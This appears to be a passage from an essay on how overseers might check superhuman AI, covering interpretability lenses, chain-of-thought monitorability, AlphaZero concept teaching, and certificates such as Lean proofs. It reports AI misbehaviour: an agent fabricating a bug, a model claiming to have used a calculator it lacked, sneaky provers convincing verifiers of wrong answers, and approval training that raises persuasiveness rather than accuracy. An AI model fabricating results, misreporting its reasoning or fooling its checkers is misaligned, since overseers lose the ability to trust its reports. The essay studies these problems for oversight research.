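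The words played a part in the model's reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

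Most of what the model holds about a concept lies outside the J-space. The researchers split the model's internal patterns for many concepts into a J-space part, which made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, and they tried to change its answer by swapping in one part of the pattern for a different concept. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent for the remainder.

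Anthropic's researchers were studying Anthropic's own models, so it helps that others have examined the work. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from experts Anthropic invited. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different developer. He is less sure of some details and expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

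### What lies outside the J-space

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the part of our brain activity that we can access. You can describe a plan to go shopping, but not how your brain is adjusting your posture as you read. If everything outside the J-space were like posture control, a model would be unable to report at least 90 per cent of its internal activity, because the J-space accounted for at most a tenth of the variation at any layer.

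But a model can often report something it was using silently if someone asks. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a passage with lines of a fixed width. The model broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of the width, yet the lens showed no numbers. Swapping the model's patterns for numbers in the forties with its patterns for numbers in the sixties didn't change where the line broke. When the researchers instead asked how long the lines were, the lens showed numbers at 20 points in the passage, and the model correctly answered 46. The same swap changed its answer to 65.

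They found something similar with grammar. The model could continue a sentence that called for an adjective while the lens showed no word for "adjective". When they first asked the model what part of speech would come next, the word appeared in the lens and the model answered correctly. Chuma and colleagues would call such knowledge contingently tacit, because a new question is enough to bring it out, much as it was with the nurses' cues.

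The figure of 90 per cent describes how much the numbers inside the model vary. A large variation may carry little knowledge, so the figure does not measure inexpressible knowledge. The lens also looks only for single tokens. It shows "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, as two separate words, and it may miss an idea that takes a whole sentence to express. It cannot show how words relate to each other, so a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show that the spider has eight legs.

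The experiments don't show that a model could state everything it knows if we asked the right question. Width, part of speech and language all have ordinary names, and the researchers chose them partly because they could check the answers. But a storm forecast can rest on thousands of faint signs that have no such names. In another test, the lens showed that a model had identified what a protein does from its raw sequence. The word the lens produced described the model's conclusion but not the features of the sequence that led to it, which an overseer would need to know to check the conclusion.

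The addition example has the same gap. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers. The intermediate results were available as words, but knowing them doesn't tell us how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache suspect that models resemble people in this respect. They cite the earlier work on addition alongside choice blindness, in which people explain choices they never made.

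### Testing and training self-reports

Researchers can test a model's report about itself by planting something for it to report. Gurnee and colleagues added the pattern for a word such as "lightning" to a model's internal activity while it read a prompt saying that someone might have implanted a thought. The model named the planted word in just over half the trials. When the researchers disabled the 1 per cent of the model's components that do most to carry J-space content from one word to the next, the rate fell to 9 per cent. Disabling the same number of random components did not cause this drop. The reports therefore depended on the model's internal activity, but the model still failed to name the word in nearly half the original trials, which makes such reports a weak basis for approving a plan.

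They also tried training Claude Haiku 4.5 to talk about its own conduct. They took about ten thousand partly finished tasks and added a question asking the model to reflect, for instance on the most honest thing it could do. The training answers applied ethical principles to the task. To test the model, they used 27 records in which an agent had looked for software bugs, found none, and secretly created one. The model had to write a short progress summary as if it were that agent, without being asked to reflect. A separate language model scored the summaries from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real.

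Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed 176 ethics-related word patterns inside the trained model, the score rose back to 0.22, so the training had worked largely by activating those patterns while the model wrote. This is encouraging for honesty, but the fabrication was in the record the model had just read. The training therefore made the model more likely to disclose information it already had, without giving it any new access to how it makes its judgements.

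### When a model has to write out its steps

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer who reads it will want to know whether the model needed those steps or had the answer without them.

In an ordinary language model, information passes through a fixed number of layers for each word. Gurnee and colleagues point out that when a task has more successive steps than those layers can handle, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in. In the (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 example, 42 reached the top of the lens's list about 8 per cent of the network's depth after 21 did. The J-space is active over roughly the middle 54 per cent of the depth. If every step took up that much depth, only six or seven would fit in the J-space's range, though a model may find shortcuts or do several steps at once.

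Addition with several numbers also goes wrong when a model has to answer directly. People add from right to left, but a language model writes its answer from left to right, so it must account for a carry before it reaches the column that produces it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that models look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, for example, the first digit of the answer depends on whether the tens column produces a carry. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units, which are too far ahead.

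Adding two numbers with random digits causes this problem in one column out of ten. Four numbers can produce a carry of up to 3, so a column is uncertain whenever its sum ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens three times as often. This fits Baeumel and colleagues' report that looking one digit ahead works fairly well for two numbers and fails for more. A model that first writes out each column from the right has each carry written down before it needs it.

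Some of the best evidence that models use written steps to reach their answers comes from suppressing the J-space, an internal workspace. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed its most active patterns, a model did much worse on school maths problems that it had to answer at once than on the same problems with written working. They suggest that the written working substituted for the missing workspace. In controlled arithmetic tasks, models also computed intermediate answers while writing their reasoning, not before they started.

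A model's written reasoning can still include steps it didn't use to reach its answer. When the Anthropic researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning in 2025, they found that the model calculated the square root of 0.64 the way it described. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one. When a user suggested an answer to a similar problem, it chose steps that would lead to that answer. Someone who didn't check the reasoning might think all three examples were equally sound.

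Written reasoning is likely to tell an overseer least about a learnt judgement. The chess network rates a move in a single pass, and the storm forecaster needs no written steps to conclude that the Coast line is in danger. If another system writes a paragraph justifying that forecast, the forecast doesn't depend on the paragraph. That system is also describing another network's skill, much as Biederman and Shiffrar described what Heimer Carlson could see, and its description might be good or bad.

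When a model does need to write out its steps, people can read them to find out what it is doing. Researchers call this monitorability, and it depends on how developers build and train the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor.

Astra is a looped transformer, which sends information through some of the same layers more than once before producing a word. Each extra pass lets the model take more steps that it never writes down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they feared other companies would take the technique further until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

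### Opening, copying and questioning a network

Researchers can also look inside networks, which they can't do with human experts, and they have already found methods that a model could not have described. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* examined three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. The models add two numbers by combining their positions around the coil, much as moving a clock's hour hand forward five hours from nine brings it to two. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a similar mechanism in the model Llama 3.1 8B, which also uses it to work out which month comes six months after August.

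Researchers can also copy a network and ask each copy a different question about the same passage, as they did with the line widths, whereas a surgeon who has answered one question about an operation will remember it when she hears the next. Researchers can change a single concept inside the network and see what changes as a result, which Dehaene and Naccache say "remains a dream for neuroscientists". They can also look for missing steps directly, without a second expert to point them out as the surgeons' colleagues did.

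So a network's knowledge may well be easier to recover than a surgeon's. But the successes so far have mostly involved skills that people already understand. The researchers who found the helix knew how addition and clocks work. If a superhuman forecasting model found a weather pattern that no meteorologist had ever named, researchers might have all of the model's numbers and still not recognise the pattern.

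Operators can test a network quickly. Suppose a network forecasts storms from 100 measurements, and its operators want to know how each pair of measurements jointly affects its forecasts. There are 4,950 pairs. Testing all four combinations of low and high values for each pair would take 19,800 forecasts, or a little over three minutes at a hundredth of a second each. A human forecaster who took a minute over each one would need 330 hours. But the operators would then have 4,950 results to interpret, and some of the network's skill might depend on combinations of three measurements, of which there are 161,700.

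## Whether people can learn what a superhuman system knows

Even if nobody can name what a network has learnt, people might pick it up by studying what the network does. Board games are a good place to test this because programs have beaten the best human players at chess since the late 1990s and at Go since 2016, and every game has an undisputed result.

### Move 37

AlphaGo baffled the people watching with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. One of the English-language commentators called it a very strange move, and the other thought it was a mistake. Google's diary of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), records that several of AlphaGo's moves that day surprised the experts.

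AlphaGo, which had trained on human games, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, according to Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. That figure reflects only how people play, so a terrible move could have the same one. AlphaGo played the move because its search and its evaluation of positions favoured it, and no spectator could check that evaluation.

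Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost five games to AlphaGo the previous October and then become an adviser to its developers. He was puzzled too, but after about ten seconds he saw how the move worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. Lee later called the move "creative and beautiful", according to Gigaom. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

A LessWrong post, *what was so great about move 37*, argues that people never properly defined words such as "creativity" and "intuition", and fitted them to AlphaGo's play after it won. This argument has some merit, because strong players often win despite their mistakes, so the win is very weak evidence that the move was good. Suppose Move 37 was equally likely to be a good move that left AlphaGo with an 80 per cent chance of winning or a mistake that cut the chance to 70 per cent. The win then raises the probability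 that the move was good from 50 per cent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53 per cent.

Fan Hui's reaction is better evidence, because he saw the point of the move before anyone knew who would win. But he also knew how strong AlphaGo was, which gave him a reason to keep looking until he found a point. Someone who has to approve moves in advance must also notice when a strange move has no point. AlphaGo lost the fourth game, so some of its moves in the match were presumably bad. To test whether Fan Hui could have approved moves reliably, someone would have to show him a mix of strange moves and blunders without telling him who had played them.

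### Teaching four grandmasters by example

A chess experiment came closer to testing this. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title.

Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a set of weights that gives every such list a score. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. They looked for weights *v* such that, at every move along the way,

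*v* · *z*(preferred line) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected line)

*z* is the layer's list of numbers for the position reached, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. If a layer had only three numbers, and the preferred line led to (2, 5, 1) while the rejected line led to (2, 3, 4), the weights (0, 1, 0) would work because 5 is more than 3. Many sets of weights satisfy the condition, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total, ignoring signs, which tends to leave most weights at zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

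To find ideas that AlphaZero had learnt late, the researchers used positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. (By the standard rating formula, the stronger version would score about 61 per cent against the weaker.) For each concept they found, they collected other positions in which the concept's weights separated the preferred line from a rejected one, and used these as teaching examples.

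Two filters removed most of the candidate concepts. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of a concept's examples, trained it on some of those examples, and tested whether what it learned carried over to the rest. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

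The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's weights from patterns in grandmasters' games and from patterns in AlphaZero's own games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

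The share of candidates kept, less than 2 per cent, doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn, because the discarded candidates included ideas that players already had and some that fitted only a single position. The grandmasters' results don't show how much of the rest is learnable either, because the researchers had picked the material for being easy to teach, at least to a network.

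Each grandmaster worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept. Then they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
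|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give its standard error as 0.12. That looks too small, because with those results and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain is still larger than chance would usually produce, but by a much narrower margin.

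A bigger problem is that no comparison group of players went through the same rounds while studying other positions, although the study did include such a comparison for the network that served as a student. A grandmaster who scored 0 out of 12 might simply have realised that the answers tended to be quiet, odd-looking moves, and started looking for those. The paper acknowledges this possibility, but argues that players at this level already search for unobvious ideas, so such a hint should affect them less than it would affect others. That is reasonable, but a second group of players would have provided evidence for or against it. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

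### What the grandmasters could not have been told

Schut and colleagues taught with examples because they had no descriptions to offer. Their method produces weights and positions, and no words.

They did explain some individual moves afterwards. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to the sensible square e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakened the shelter around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. Any strong player can follow this line, try other replies for Black, and judge the final position.

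In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moved its queen to d2 and prepared to give up a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two examples have in common. Their best description, which would fit a great deal of good chess, is that the concept exploits the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and defensive ends, often by placing pieces better. They also mapped how the concept relates to ones that people have named and found a link to gaining space, but a player still can't tell from this when to use it. Yet the grandmaster who trained on this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

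So a grandmaster could check the reasons given for the moves, but the idea that supposedly connected them was left unstated. Players also need to judge a move correctly once they have found it. The earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes grandmasters who mentioned AlphaZero's move but misjudged it and chose a different one.

The gap between human and machine ideas may be narrower than this suggests. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) recovered many human chess concepts from the network, although it had never seen a human game. A grandmaster therefore already shares many concepts with AlphaZero, but an overseer in a field that people understand less well might share far fewer with the system they oversee.

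### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence on a far larger scale. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo, a superhuman Go program, choose its own move in every position and estimate the chance of winning after its move and after the human's. They scored each human move as

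quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gave a 55 per cent chance of winning and the professional's gave 52, the professional's move scored 97. The average quality of professionals' moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017.

Novelty also rose. Shin and colleagues scored each game by subtracting from 60 the number of the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before, so a game that left known paths at move 10 scored 50. Before 2016, these new moves were about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, so the difference shrank to about 0.09. On these figures, professionals' new moves had become almost as good as their familiar ones, but not better.

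Players could have got these results by memorising what a program does, so Shin and colleagues tested for this. They removed the 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by that point 99 per cent of games have left every recorded sequence. So did replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records and dated them just before AlphaGo's arrival, so that a copied move would no longer count as new. Novelty still rose almost exactly as it had without the added moves.

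This is good evidence against rote learning of whole openings. It is weaker evidence that players grasped the programs' principles, because a player can use a memorised corner sequence in thousands of positions that are new as a whole. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may also be a memorised second choice. The scores come from KataGo, so players who train with similar programs could score better partly by learning to favour the same moves.

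Other research suggests a good deal of copying. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that human moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017. Go players also have a history of deferring to authority. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, recounts how Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a popular opening move in 1996, and professionals soon stopped playing it despite its respectable record. Beheim studied 118,348 games going back to 1600 and found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disturbance in opening moves. He looked at the very start of the game, including the first two moves, so there could still have been larger changes slightly later in the game.

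The evidence that AI caused the improvement is better. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed elite play, describes a comparison in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also summarises *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), which found that the quality of play stayed fairly flat until a free program came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more.

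That timing suggests that testing their own ideas helped professionals learn. They had been able to study Move 37 for most of a year before their play improved. In 2017 they became able to enter their own positions into a program and see how it evaluated their ideas. Schut and colleagues suggest extending their experiment in a similar way, by having grandmasters play out their preferred moves and see how AlphaZero replied.

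### Training an overseer until she can check a step

Teaching overseers something new can let them check a step they couldn't check before. Kojima did this for himself with chicks. The grid operators could try it with the storm forecaster by studying several hundred old storms alongside the network's forecasts and the lines that broke. They would then predict the damage from storms they had not seen and check how often they were right. If they became good enough, they could judge the claim that the Coast line is in danger, even if neither they nor the network could explain why.

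Operators could not do any of this in the six hours before a storm. They would have to train in advance, and perhaps again whenever the developers replaced the network. Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, lost three games to a version of AlphaGo in 2017 and said that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong". Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, note that a newer version beat that one by 89 games to 11 a few months later. Anyone who had learnt to play like the earlier version would have learnt some of its mistakes.

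Training also makes the overseer's own judgement tacit. She can now say that the forecast looks right, but a colleague who asks why will learn about as little from her as she did from the network. The colleague would have to rely on her record and on the conditions Kahneman and Klein set for trusting any expert's intuition.

An operator's judgement is useful only if it fails in different cases from the network's. If the network gets 10 of 100 forecasts wrong, and she rejects seven of those and 18 of the 90 right ones, she approves 75 forecasts, of which three are wrong. This cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. But if she has learnt mainly by imitating the network, so that its mistakes look as convincing to her as its successes, and she rejects a fifth of each, she approves 80 forecasts, of which eight are wrong. The error rate is then still 10 per cent.

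The chess experiment can't distinguish these two operators, because it counted a grandmaster's answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's. That shortcut is sensible in chess because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person. To train someone to oversee the storm forecaster, the grid company would have to grade her answers against the lines that actually broke, and include many storms that the forecaster got wrong.

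## Plans and results that can be checked without being understood

You can check a finished sudoku without being good at sudoku, because you only have to look for repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes. The finished puzzle is a certificate, meaning evidence that lets someone confirm a result without knowing how it was found. Certificates are the best reply to the argument that no overseer can approve superhuman plans by judging the reasons for them. If a plan comes with a certificate, it doesn't matter whether the system reached the plan by reasoning, learnt judgement or luck.

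### Finding factors and checking them

Checking a certificate can take far less work than finding it. Suppose you want two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. The obvious method is to try dividing by each prime number in turn, and the first that works is 83, the 23rd prime. Confirming that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes only one multiplication. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), can find the answer at once, and the person checking it doesn't need to know about this shortcut.

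The difference in effort between factoring a number and checking its factors grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number with computing that would have taken one processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can check the result by multiplying the two factors in a tiny fraction of a second.

Some claims have no certificate this simple. Showing that 8,053 is prime by trial division means listing 24 failed divisions, and a checker would have to repeat them all. (Mathematicians have found shorter certificates for large primes, using extra theory.) An overseer often needs to check claims of this kind, such as that no line will overload or that no attacker can get in, and one good example can't prove them.

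### Ramanujan's unexplained results

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) is the best-known example of a person who produced correct results without explaining them. Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* repeats a story about a puzzle that a friend gave Ramanujan. (HCH is a hypothetical scheme in which people answer a hard question by repeatedly splitting it into easier ones.) A street has between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. The house numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as those to its right. What is that house's number, and how many houses are on the street?

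Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When his friend asked how he had done it, he said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, had asked himself which one, and the answer had come to him. That explains almost nothing about how he found it, but anyone can check that on a street of 288 houses, the numbers on either side of house 204 have the same sum. The numbers below 204 add up to 20,706. All 288 numbers add up to 41,616, and subtracting 20,706 and 204 leaves 20,706 for the numbers above 204.

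Most of Ramanujan's results were much harder to check. He compiled nearly 3,900, mainly identities and equations, and usually left out the proofs, so other mathematicians had to find their own. They have proved nearly all of them correct, but it took decades. He published one conjecture in 1916 that Pierre Deligne did not prove until 1974.

Ramanujan was also sometimes wrong. He told the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy that he had a formula for the number of primes below any given number, and that its error stayed small no matter how large the number was. The formula is very accurate for the numbers in any table, but its error eventually grows without limit. Hardy could not have worked out from how the idea came to Ramanujan that this claim was false and most of the others were true.

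Zhu thinks that step-by-step reasoning is good enough to verify Ramanujan's results, but doubts that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. A reader commented under the post that to understand an AI theorem-prover that reasoned like Ramanujan, people might have to disentangle convoluted algorithms and develop new theory to explain why they work. The work involved could grow much faster than the amount of computing the prover uses, whereas the work of checking a fully written-out proof grows roughly with its length. An overseer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true should therefore ask for a proof rather than try to understand how the prover found it.

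### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians usually skip steps they expect readers to fill in. A formal proof includes every step, in a language precise enough for a program to check that each one follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean is the most widely used of these languages in current AI work. A formal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even would go roughly like this.

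1. Let *a* and *b* be even. By the definition of "even", there are whole numbers *k* and *m* with *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*.
2. Then *a* + *b* = 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*).
3. Since *k* + *m* is a whole number, *a* + *b* is even.

The program can check the proof without an explanation of why anyone thought of *k* + *m*. The part of Lean that accepts or rejects a proof is also small enough for people to inspect, and anyone can rerun the check.

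But Lean checks only what somebody typed in. Suppose a careless translator defines an even number as "twice some number" and forgets to require a *whole* number. Then 7 is even, because it is twice 3.5, and Lean will accept a correct proof of that. So a person still has to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, which are usually far shorter than the proof. In August 2026, OpenAI presented ten results by an internal model in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and took responsibility for their correctness. The document runs to 249 pages, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) by the company noze, and each result has a formal proof. Noze said it had no standing to judge the mathematics but could still discuss how OpenAI had guaranteed it.

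### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger set of results, 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions a procedure for revising the papers, and OpenAI needed that procedure within a day of the release.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. About 42 per cent of the main results have complete Lean proofs, or 300 of 719 manuscripts according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and accepts that some of the unformalised results may be flawed.

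On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error, a plus sign in place of a minus, broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Checking that argument in Lean would have exposed the error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Infobae credits experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found them in an internal audit.

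These numbers are a poor guide to how many errors remain, because few people have had time to read the papers closely. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Bad writing makes the errors hard to find. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. This matters much less when a result has a Lean proof, but without one the only way to check the result is to read the paper.

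How often the model fails also has no bearing on a result with a valid certificate. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and reported on 372 of them, or about 9 per cent, which would be a terrible record if readers had to trust its answers without checking them. For results without a certificate, it matters a great deal how many of the model's apparent proofs turned out to be wrong. This is one reason to support Sutherland's request that OpenAI publish the problems the model could not solve.

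Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that even for the results with Lean proofs, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A different mismatch has been found in OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. That solution was not among the 722 manuscripts. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the solution's Lean code with the accompanying paper and found that they don't correspond. Hansen still thinks the code accurately reflects a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

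If Hansen is right, the theorem is true and has a certificate, but the certificate doesn't cover the explanation people are reading. This wouldn't affect an overseer who wanted only the result, but one who applied the paper's method to another problem would be relying on steps that no program had checked.

### Whether an unreadable proof gives knowledge

Long before Lean, philosophers argued about proofs that nobody can read. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing it to well over a thousand cases and having a computer check them, which took more than a thousand hours.

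Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians count as a proof. Until then, he thought, a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through it and confirm every step. No one could do that with this proof, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that the computer worked properly, much as belief in an experimental result rests on evidence about the instruments. He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who start accepting "Simon says" as a step in a proof after the proofs of a genius named Simon become too long for anyone else to follow. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, and was better only because we have good grounds for trusting computers.

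Paul Teller replied that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it isn't part of what makes it a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations without going through every step themselves. The history of this theorem is also a reason not to trust a proof too much because it is surveyable. Alfred Kempe published a short, readable proof of it in 1879, and Percy Heawood didn't find the mistake until eleven years later.

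Tymoczko was right that an overseer who accepts a machine-checked proof is trusting a machine. But trusting a checker is much safer than trusting Simon, because people can read the checker's code, give it deliberately broken proofs, and run the same proof through a second checker that other people wrote. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the whole four-colour theorem, including the computer calculations, so belief in the theorem no longer depends on Appel and Haken's programs. A superhuman prover might conceivably find a bug in one checker, but finding a proof that exploits bugs in several would be much harder.

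### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Most reasoning isn't written in Lean, so researchers have also tried to make ordinary written solutions easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two language models from the GPT-4 family, a large prover and a much smaller verifier, on school maths problems. Each round of training had two stages.

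1. The verifier learnt to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture of the provers' earlier work.
2. The prover learnt to play two roles. In its helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In its sneaky role, it earned one for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier found convincing.

The next verifier trained on the new tricks as well. The aim was a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects incorrect ones from any prover of the same kind (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues accepted approximate versions of both.

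For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, often solving the same problem several ways. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. After the two-role training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's. The helpful prover solved more problems than the original model but fewer than the prover trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

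The method worked when the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover didn't help either, perhaps because the sneaky prover could then predict its mistakes more easily. The researchers warn that they may not have found the best settings for the extreme sizes.

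The researchers could reward the prover correctly only because they knew the right answer to every problem. Later in 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied a model that learned from people's approval without such answers. The model got better at persuading people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. Training a model to convince a checker can therefore make its work easier or harder to check, depending on whether anything penalises convincing mistakes.

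Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the legibility tax by using any method to find its answer and then writing a separate proof for the reader. The proof certifies the answer but need not show how the model found it. This approach should work well in mathematics, but it gives a dishonest model more freedom to mislead in fields where nobody can check every step.

### Which parts of a plan can have a certificate

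In the plan to open the Ridge line, the operators can compute the load on every line after any outage they name. They can also turn "no line will overload" into a finite list of checks. Suppose the region has 1,000 lines and the software needs a hundredth of a second for each case. Checking the loss of every single line takes 10 seconds, and checking all 499,500 pairs takes 83 minutes. Checking all 166,167,000 combinations of three would take one computer 19 days, but 77 computers could finish in the six hours before the storm.

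The operators cannot compute where the storm will go or which lines it will break. They might avoid needing to know by requiring a plan that survives the loss of *any* one line, which can be certified without a forecast. Shifting output between power stations might achieve this at a higher cost. Opening the Ridge line doesn't qualify, because it makes some other outages worse. Suppose the checks show that opening it prevents a cascade if the Coast line fails, but causes an equally bad one if either of two other lines fails. Assuming only one line fails, the plan is worth carrying out only when the Coast line is more likely to fail than the other two combined. The operators can work out from the calculations exactly which probabilities to compare, but they have to get the probabilities from the forecaster.

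They can't compute what people will do, either. Staff in a neighbouring control room might notice that a healthy line is out of service and ask for it back, or a tired operator might reconnect it at the wrong moment. Written instructions make this less likely, but no one can prove that people will follow them.

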